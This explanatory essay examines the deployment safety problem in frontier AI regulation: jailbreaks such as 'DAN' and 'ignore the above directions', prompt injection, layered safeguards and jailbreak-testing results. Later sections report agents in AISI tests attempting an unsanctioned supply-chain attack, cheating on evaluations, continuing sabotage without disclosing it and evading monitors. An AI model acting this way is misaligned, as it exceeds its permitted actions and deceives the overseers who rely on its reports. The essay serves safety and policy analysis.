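# The deployment safety problem in frontier AI regulation

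## What the 2023 paper called the deployment safety problem

The deployment safety problem is the difficulty of keeping a general-purpose AI model from causing harm once people are using it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) named it in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper on how governments might oversee the most capable AI models. They listed it as one of three problems that make such models harder to regulate than ordinary software. The other two are that dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release and that models can spread to people regulators cannot reach.

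The paper has 24 authors. Some worked at companies that build frontier models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft), others at universities such as Toronto and Cambridge, and others at policy institutes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the lead author, Markus Anderljung, headed the policy team. On the first page they warn that, in a group of this size, authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim. Anderljung told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, that some co-authors were less sure than he was about the regulation they proposed. In a short summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager accepted that readers would suspect a bias towards company interests, and called the suspicion "healthy". On deployment safety, however, the company employees signed a statement that their own industry's protections do not reliably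 work, which does not obviously serve their interests.

### Frontier models, deployment and safeguards

A foundation model is a model trained on very broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text, and this fairly simple training gives them skills as different as translation, answering questions and completing computer code.

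Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they wanted, such as testing before release, happen before anyone knows what a model can do, so a definition limited to proven dangers would apply too late. They counted a capability as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without the model. This added risk is now usually called marginal risk.

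The definition leaves out narrow systems, even very dangerous ones. A program that only searches for toxic molecules falls outside it, because its builder can foresee the harm and more targeted law can address it. As a first way to identify frontier models in advance, the authors suggested looking for those trained with a very large amount of computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. They conceded that none of this was precise enough to write into law, and some of them would have preferred to define the category by whether a developer is trying to exceed existing capabilities.

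Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer can do this through a chatbot, through a programming interface (an API) that lets other companies build the model into their products, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. With a chatbot or an API, the model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch how people use it, restrict it or withdraw it. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a deployed model from causing harm. Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse, limit who gets access, and train models to refuse certain requests.

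### The argument

The paper's section on deployment safety is three paragraphs long, and part of the reasoning is in the overview before it. Together, the passages form an argument with four premises.

The deployment safety problem arises partly because developers cannot specify exactly what they want a model to do, or ensure that it does it. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and developers discover that behaviour largely by testing the model. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable control of powerful models "a largely unsolved technical problem". The problem covers accidents as well as attacks, and in their summary they put accidents first, noting that an AI system can cause harm that neither its user nor its developer intends. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Anderljung added a more speculative worry, that a model might be "deceptively misaligned",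 meaning that it appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Punishing malicious users would not address either case.

The next premise is that people who do mean harm find ways round safeguards and change their methods when developers respond. One method is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. Anderljung's favourite example from the early ChatGPT was a long message telling the model that it was now "DAN", short for Do Anything Now, and no longer bound by its maker's restrictions. Another method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in material that the model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction from the user or developer. In the paper's example, an email looks harmless to its recipient but contains instructions to send the recipient's data elsewhere, and an AI email assistant may follow them.

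*AI governance challenges part 2*, a restatement of the problem by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, helps explain why such crude tricks worked. It covers only closed models, which users can talk to but cannot copy or alter. A chat application built on such a model usually adds a system prompt, which contains developer's instructions that the user does not see, to every request. The model receives the instructions and the request as a single stretch of ordinary language, and the applications CFG described did not distinguish between them. A user could therefore sometimes override the developer's instructions by opening with "ignore the above directions". CFG classes this as prompt injection, but it fits better with jailbreaks because the user types it openly. The attack requires little technical knowledge, and by the time CFG wrote, researchers had built a tool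 that produced jailbreaks automatically.

The third difficulty is that the harm in an output often depends on facts the developer cannot see, which would be true even if the model obeyed its developer perfectly. Copywriting is useful when a company does it for its own staff and harmful when a propagandist does it. Altering a photograph of someone may be art or harassment, depending on whether that person agreed. CFG distinguishes capabilities that are dangerous in themselves, such as deceiving users to reach a goal, from generic ones, such as reading and writing. A developer can try to remove the dangerous capabilities one by one, but a language model without the generic ones would be useless. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours about a colleague who asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for a deceptive email that would get a particular politician to click a link. The colleague explained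 that he was a cybersecurity researcher studying such attacks, and the model helped. His explanation was true, but a criminal could have typed the same words. Blocking the request would have stopped both of them, which is an example of what the paper calls the misuse-use tradeoff.

Finally, developers do not know every dangerous capability they need to guard against. A foundation model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and users regularly find capabilities that its developers did not expect. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that safeguards should have some chance of working against dangers nobody has identified yet, which is difficult for a filter to do.

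Some of these premises are more permanent than others. Better engineering could weaken the claims about control and jailbreaks, and the authors acknowledged that researchers were making progress against jailbreaks. More testing could reduce the number of unknown capabilities. The problem of context looks harder to solve, because training can't tell a model whether a user is really a security researcher, so somebody has to verify it.

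The premises don't prove that safeguards must fail. *Frontier AI Regulation* says that attackers had got through "in some cases", and that it was "unclear" whether developers would ever be able to prevent misuse reliably. The argument doesn't require certain failure, because it depends on the size of the harm as well as the rate of failure. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 is excellent if the hundredth produces a rude poem, but it may be worthless if the result is a usable weapon. The problem therefore gets worse as models become more capable, even if safeguards remain just as effective.

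Many AI laws and proposals regulate those who use AI in sensitive settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure. The authors thought such rules valuable but expected them to leave some of the gravest risks unaddressed. If a dangerous capability surfaces after release, it is available to anyone using the model, and the worst of those users (criminals, terrorists, hostile states) will be harder to regulate than an electricity company. The authors therefore concluded that regulation should cover a model's development, its general deployment, and the period after release when people continue to extend it.

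This conclusion depends on all three problems the paper describes. The deployment safety problem alone would support something narrower, perhaps a duty on developers to keep their safeguards working for as long as they offer a model. The case for intervening before release rests mostly on the other two.

### Telling the three problems apart

Others have adopted the three-way division. CFG devoted one article to each problem, and *Chapter 4*, a textbook chapter on governance by Martinet, Grey and Cizem from the French Center for AI Safety, uses the same three as headings. The categories are easy to confuse, but a few cases help distinguish them.

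Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software, but a user gets the software from it anyway with a jailbreak. This is a failure of deployment safety because the developer knew the model could write such software and kept the model on its own servers, but the safeguard failed.

Testers may miss a dangerous ability that users then discover months after release. The model would have no safeguard against it, because nobody knew one was needed. Anderljung and colleagues called this the unexpected capabilities problem and cited milder precedents. Users discovered only after release that telling a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" caused it to malfunction.

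The proliferation problem arises when a model itself spreads beyond its developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms. Filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall or update those copies. Someone can also steal the weights before the model is deployed. The 2023 paper also uses the term for imitation, and estimates that Google DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

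Anderljung worried most about the three problems occurring in sequence. In the scenario he described to 80,000 Hours, a developer trains a model, adds protections against the dangers it knows about and releases it. Then a capability turns up that should never have been widely available, but the weights are already in circulation and no one can take them back.

Fine-tuning a hosted model is a harder case. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The customer uploads the examples, the developer's servers adjust the model's weights to fit them, and the customer uses the adjusted copy through the API. Anderljung and colleagues discussed this under unexpected capabilities, because the extra training can give a model skills that the original tests did not measure. But they also listed restrictions on fine-tuning among the safeguards for a model that poses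 severe risks but has some safe uses.

Both placements seem right, depending on what the examples do. If they teach the model more virology, the developer's risk assessment is out of date. If they weaken its training to refuse, a safeguard has failed, though the model may be no more capable than before. Neither case is proliferation while the adjusted copy stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect the examples, test the result and switch it off. If the weights were published, the customer could do the same training on a private machine without anyone else knowing.

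### From forecast to present danger

In 2023 much of this was a forecast. The 2023 paper said that deployed models did "not yet appear" to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet its definition, and argued that regulators should prepare for the next generation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. AISI said the results support the "Critical" rating for both models, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew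 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the safeguards have to hold back but give little indication of what an ordinary customer can get the models to do. OpenAI names the same two routes to severe harm that the 2023 argument started from, malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, though with tighter limits on who may use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

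## How well safeguards on deployed models hold

Researchers test whether users can defeat a model's safeguards and, separately, whether a model causes harm that nobody asked for. They know much more about the first kind of failure.

### What each layer can stop

The best-protected models have several safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. OpenAI describes one such set of safeguards in the system card, or safety document, released with GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is a family of models from mid-2026, the strongest of which is GPT-5.6 Sol.

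A user who asks Sol for prohibited help first has to get past its training to refuse. The model can judge the user only by the conversation, so a plausible lie may be enough. In OpenAI's tests, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests, slightly less than the 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It also refused far fewer harmless biology questions, about 1%, down from 8%. Making the model more useful to honest biologists may have made it slightly less safe, which would be a small example of the misuse-use tradeoff.

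Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, so they can block an answer even after a jailbreak makes the model write it. One of Sol's filters examines the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output until a second check determines whether to block it. Another filter scans every conversation for biological and cyber topics and passes the relevant ones to a slower model, which checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules. On deliberately difficult examples, the combined system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases it should have flagged, but only 80.6% of the cyber cases.

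Account monitoring follows a user over time. Ten questions that look harmless individually may look suspicious together, and someone who keeps probing attracts attention even if every attempt fails. OpenAI can respond by tightening the filters on an account, asking the user to apply for vetted access, or banning the account. It calls this "a coarse tool", because people defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as people attacking them. The response can also come too late, after the user has the answer.

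Restricted access applies before the conversation starts. OpenAI blocks the most sensitive cyber and biology help for the general public and unlocks some of it for people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. These checks give OpenAI information about who is asking that a text filter lacks. They won't stop a vetted person who turns malicious, or a thief with a vetted person's login.

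### Why the attacker has the easier task

A developer has to block every input that would work, because an attacker needs only one. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and calculated that an attacker could combine them in more than 100 million ways. A safeguard that stopped 99.9% of those combinations would still let about 100,000 through. Someone trying combinations at random would expect to find one that works after roughly a thousand attempts, which software can easily make.

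Using several layers of safeguards makes an attack less likely to succeed, because it must get through all of them. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get through. In practice the failures are often related, since an attacker can search for an input that gets past every layer. OpenAI trains its biology refusals and its filters separately to reduce shared weaknesses.

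Serious misuse usually takes many exchanges, which also helps developers. OpenAI thinks that meaningful help with a cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of steps, and that finding a new jailbreak for each one would quickly become a great deal of work. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned.

### Two models held and two broke

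Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, compared four leading models in July 2026. They drew 1,000 random combinations of the 67 jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) put together another 500. They tried all 1,500 on each model, with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They tested combinations that did well on a small sample of requests on larger samples, up to 72 requests in each domain. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it obtained usable help on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain.

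| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok at $24 if the attacker wants only cyber help. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July with the problem addressed.

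Finding no jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws is statistically consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The automatic scoring also missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a sample, though it rarely counted a failure as a success. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so the test measured compliance more than the usefulness of the answers.

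The most important limit of FAR.AI's testing is that it used only fixed attacks, in plain chat, and not adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to improve the next attempt. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) included adaptive attacks and tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all fixed attempts to disguise a request, but most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

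Sol did worse in AISI's tests. In every round of testing before Sol's release, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and some kept working through long tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expected to find more. AISI's testers had help that criminals lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the filters. So Sol resisted low-effort, widely available attacks but not attacks by experts with inside information. Both results matter, because some attackers are lone amateurs and others, such as hostile states, may be closer to AISI's testers.

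### Whether safeguards are improving

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) has the clearest sign of progress. AISI's red team needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Even so, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

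That comparison covers only two systems, which is too few to show a trend. The 2026 figures mostly concern cyber misuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. In AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, a single jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI has since reported that, in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Those tests measure the model's refusals without the other layers of safeguards, and they don't show how long an expert would need to find a jailbreak.

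There is stronger evidence that developers' effort drives these differences. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard it is to jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms, because its developer had built more protection against biological misuse. Newer versions aren't always safer. Grok 4.5 blocked the universal jailbreaks for biology that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four domains Timm and colleagues found at least a comparable number of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. They credit the two strongest models' results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

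This evidence refutes a strong version of the 2023 paper's premise, that anyone determined could quickly get round any safeguard. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The paper itself claimed only that reliable prevention might stay out of reach. That claim still stands, because developers can make attacks much harder but no one has shown that they can stop them every time.

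An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can also try Grok, so the public's protection depends heavily on whichever model has the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to help. AISI says the cost of building a model with any given ability has tended to fall quickly, so more developers will reach it. In its view, strong safeguards on the leading models mainly give others time to prepare.

### Harm nobody asked for

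The evidence on the other premise, that developers cannot ensure how a model behaves, comes mostly from agents, which are models that use tools for multi-step tasks. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI carried out 122 runs of two cyber challenges in which agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to get the maintainer of a real project to accept malicious code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

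AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards to measure what they could do. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, nobody had told the agents whether they could deal with real people. Hyrax attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replied that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. That is fair, and the test reveals little about how often customers will see such behaviour. But no user asked for an attack on a stranger's project, and the safeguards AISI had switched off exist mainly to stop people misusing the model.

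The agents may have thought that the internet was part of the exercise. Anthropic found four separate incidents in which an outside evaluator had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it. Confusion seems a good explanation for those incidents, but in the passage that Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people.

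Cheating is a more common and usually milder form of the same problem. An agent cheats when it reaches its goal by a forbidden method or by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Sol attempted it in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. OpenAI suspects that training models to persist with difficult work is partly responsible.

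Deliberate sabotage looks much rarer. AISI also tested whether Sol would undermine AI safety research it had been asked to do, and confirmed no case of it doing so unprompted. When testers gave Sol a task in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, according to OpenAI, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4. In 76% of the runs where it continued, Sol discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. AISI advised caution about the low rates because its tests covered a limited range of scenarios and Sol sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

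A low average rate is more reassuring for cheating by agents than for jailbreaks, because an attacker searches for the one input that works, however rare, while nobody is searching for the conditions that make an agent cheat. The total harm from cheating depends on how often it happens in ordinary use, how many tasks people assign and how much damage each lapse can do. At a rate of 1%, a million tasks would still produce 10,000 cases of cheating, though most would presumably be trivial.

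Developers have begun to add safeguards against misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse by the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. But AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These findings are compatible, since everyday coding and a hacking exercise offer different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors rely on, has become less revealing, and that the model can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to.

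### How an imperfect safeguard can be good enough

Developers argue that safeguards don't have to stop every possible attempt at misuse. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to make this argument rigorous. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. It then enters that estimate in an "uplift model", which calculates how much the required effort discourages misuse and how much risk remains. The developer repeats this process while the AI model is deployed, so that it can respond if the risk rises.

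Some invented numbers show how such a calculation could work. Suppose that 200 people a year try to build a certain weapon with a model's help. Without the model, 1 in 1,000 would succeed. With an unprotected model, which answers every request, 1 in 100 would. The unprotected model would therefore raise the expected number of successes by 1.8 a year, from 0.2 to 2.

Now suppose that red-teamers need 40 hours to defeat the safeguards, and that only 5% of the 200 would keep trying that long without losing their accounts. Ten people then get the model's full help, which adds 0.09 successes a year, or one every eleven years. The safeguards have removed 95% of the added risk, even though anyone persistent enough can defeat them. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the weapon, and one extra attack in eleven years would be intolerable if it started a pandemic.

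Repeating the estimate matters because the figure can change overnight. If someone posts a working jailbreak online and half of the 200 use it, the added risk rises tenfold, to 0.9 a year. If the developer notices and fixes the problem within two weeks, the added risk for that year is only about 0.12.

The 5% figure is probably the least reliable, since would-be mass murderers can't readily be surveyed about how long they would keep trying. The people who persist may also be the most able. If one in ten of those ten people would succeed with the model's help, they alone would account for about one attack a year, which would be easy to miss behind a reassuring average. Red-team hours are also uncertain, because a novice may need far longer than an expert, but far less time with good automated tools.

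The calculation also assumes that people who give up on this model give up altogether. FAR.AI's results suggest that many could switch to a weaker model instead. This model's developer could then truthfully show that its own model adds little risk, even if the number of attacks hardly fell. The 40 hours also apply only to people who have to defeat a safeguard, and someone whose request looks innocent doesn't have to.

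## When harm depends on context the model cannot see

Harmful requests can look innocent because many of the capabilities that worry regulators are dual-use, meaning they serve both harmful and beneficial ends. Often the same output can do either. For example, a description of a software flaw can help the developer fix it or an intruder exploit it.

### What it costs to stop misuse

In March 2023, four months before the white paper on frontier regulation, Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, described misuse as a chain of events that people can interrupt at three stages. Before the misuse, they can withhold the capabilities a wrongdoer needs. A developer can limit the AI capabilities by training a model to be bad at a harmful task, filtering its answers or turning away suspicious customers, and others can limit the non-AI ones, as governments do when they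 restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons. After the misuse, spam filters and fact-checkers can keep the harm from reaching its victims. After the harm, authorities can prosecute the wrongdoer and change the rules. For example, a Harvard student used GPT-2 in 2019 to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and the US government's comments website later added tests to keep out bots, partly in response.

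Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff, and they suggest estimating it by multiplying two ratios. In simplified form:

(harm from all misuse ÷ value of all legitimate use) × (share of misuse stopped ÷ share of legitimate use stopped)

They call these the value ratio and the targetedness ratio. If their product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than it causes, not counting what it costs to run.

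Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so each day it stops 95 harmful requests and refuses about 100,000 legitimate ones. Even with a high targetedness ratio of 95, the filter is worth having only if the average misuse does at least 1,050 times as much harm as the average refusal, because legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, but an insulting poem probably does not.

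A better filter would help mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks from 1% to 0.1% would let through 90,000 more honest requests a day, while catching every harmful request would block only five more.

A filter cannot separate honest users from dishonest ones if they type the same words. Suppose that 100,000 requests in a day ask for a short email reminding a colleague of a deadline and asking them to open the attachment. Ten of these come from criminals who will use the email for phishing, which means deceiving people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. A filter based only on the text must give all 100,000 requests the same score, so it refuses everyone or no one. Refusing half of them at random would stop five criminals and 49,995 other people. The targetedness ratio is 1 whatever the developer does, so refusal makes sense only if the misuse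 does more harm in total than the legitimate use does good.

Anderljung and Hazell accept that restricting capabilities is a blunt method, because a developer acts before anyone knows what the user will do with an output, whereas people who intervene later can see what the user did with it. They would still restrict capabilities where later defences are inadequate, where the potential harm is large, or where a measure barely affects honest users. Their example of the first case is nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that governments try to limit who has them. The third case includes measures that don't block any outputs, such as keeping records that let the police, with a warrant, trace a piece of text to the account that produced it, though this reduces users' privacy.

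### Whether a model can be safe in itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, an attacker can withhold the incriminating part of a plan from the model.

Their first example is phishing. The malicious part of a phishing email is usually the attachment or the web page behind the link. The model never sees either, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing phishing emails.

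They make a similar argument about pathogens. Information on how to create them is already online, they say, and the hard parts for a terrorist are getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. Most questions that arise in doing this are about general biology, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

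Their remaining example is disinformation. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context separately. They cite research finding that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

Narayanan and Kapoor do want models to refuse to produce outputs that are harmful whoever asks for them, such as sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't know who has consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to refuse all nude images, because the legitimate uses lost are much less valuable than email. This reasoning applies the value ratio to a case where the targetedness ratio is close to 1. They also say their argument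 applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, so it is of little help with agents that misbehave without anyone asking them to.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusion is that defences against misuse belong mostly downstream, at the points where attackers use what a model has produced. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Defenders would then use red-teaming mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer would only embarrass itself by showing that its model is useful to hackers if it can't prevent that use.

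They also want assessors to judge a model by its marginal risk. Working with a larger group of researchers, they applied this test and found that openly released models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the production of non-consensual intimate images. Such findings go out of date as models improve.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had already made a related case against the white paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared models to computers and pens, whose makers cannot ensure that nobody will use them for harm, and described a model as a mathematical function that does nothing until someone connects it to something. He therefore argued for use-based regulation, which binds those who apply AI to a particular purpose, not those who build the model.

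Under Howard's proposal, a person who does harm with a model would be liable, and its maker generally would not be unless it was negligent. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks beforehand. Society would also protect the places where an attack would have to happen, such as chemical laboratories. If AI can find a weak point, he reasons, defenders can use AI to find it too. He admits that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but thinks it much smaller than restricting the world's computers. (He had a separate fear that licensing would concentrate power.)

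Howard is right that no one can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, but a safeguard that removes 95% of the added risk may still be well worth having, and regulators rarely demand a guarantee from anyone else. The comparison with pens also fits published weights much better than hosted models. A pen manufacturer doesn't see what its customers write, whereas a company running a chatbot receives every request and can cut off the person sending it.

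Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious version of the same position in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They observe that a model used for hiring, children's stories and computer code raises different concerns in each setting. A rule covering all these uses can rely on little except the model's technical properties, such as the amount of training computation, which are poor guides to harm. They therefore prefer rules aimed at uses and consequences. They would accept rules based on technical properties as a last resort, if rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities under similar conditions, so the two groups seem to disagree less in practice than their general positions suggest.

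### Recovering some of the context

Cullen O'Keefe, one of the white paper's lead authors, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed that many safeguards belong in the wider system, but argued that intervening directly on the model is sometimes best and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful. This is a modest claim, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of it by allowing exceptions. Its importance depends on how many other cases resemble those exceptions.

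Use-based regulation has problems of its own. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025), a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, says that laws described as regulating use often apply before anyone has done harm. They require firms across the economy to complete risk assessments before using AI, as Colorado's 2024 law and parts of the EU's AI Act do. Regulating use can therefore burden far more companies than regulating a handful of developers would.

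Ball's other objection concerns scale. If criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to each one, while the developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Ball thinks it unjust to leave this burden entirely to law enforcement and the taxpayer. He expects prosecution to remain the main way of policing crime committed with AI, but wants developers to share the work.

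Account monitoring provides some of the context that a single request lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring far easier than building safety into a model, partly because investigators may be able to compare an account's requests with an actual attack.

A whole account can reveal much more than a single request. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter flags 1% of an honest user's requests and 20% of an attacker's, which makes it a poor guide to any single request. If each account makes 50 requests and the developer investigates accounts with five or more flags, it would investigate about 98% of attackers and roughly one in 7,000 honest users. This assumes that flags fall on honest users at random, but in reality they would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as professional security testers.

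Verification can help separate the tester from the attacker. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes relying on institutional membership or on identity checks like those that banks make, because these are harder to fake than a claim typed into a chat. In its example, a question that draws on virology activates a gate inside the model. A separate program detects this and stops the model if the user doesn't have permission to use virology knowledge. The model can then answer a question from a vaccine laboratory's account and refuse the same question from an anonymous one.

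### Phishing, pathogens and software flaws

The case for downstream defences is strongest for phishing. The requests are ordinary, the legitimate uses are enormous, and no credential separates people who should be writing emails from people who shouldn't. Anderljung and Hazell similarly suggest that the most effective measures may be those that protect the recipient. They considered detecting AI-written text, but an OpenAI detector available at the time identified 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a targetedness ratio of only about 3. A mail scanner can flag a sender's address that differs by one letter from a colleague's, regardless of who wrote the message. The developer can probably help most by detecting when one account writes thousands of personalised messages to strangers.

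There are good reasons to restrict models' help with pathogen design. Protecting people after a pathogen is released is very hard, and one successful attack could do more harm than an immense number of refusals. Relatively few people have a legitimate use for the most dangerous knowledge, and many of them work at institutions that can vouch for them. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that restrictions can help without blocking all bioengineering requests. These results aren't conclusive, because the tests behind them provide little evidence on whether the restrictions would stop a patient attacker who divides a project into questions that each look harmless.

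A developer could go further and keep the knowledge out of the model. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for hard limits on what models may do, separate from the effort to make them follow people's preferences. They list control of the training data as one way to impose those limits. A model that never learned a technique doesn't need to judge who is asking about it, but it also can't help the vaccine laboratory, so the tradeoff remains.

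Restrictions on general-purpose models do not prevent the misuse of specialised ones. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program designed to avoid toxic molecules, and reversed the setting so that it sought them. Anderljung and Hazell recount that within a few hours, running on a 2015 laptop, it had designed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the program from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell therefore think that controls outside AI, such as screening orders at companies that synthesise chemicals, probably matter even more. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the physical steps supports the same conclusion.

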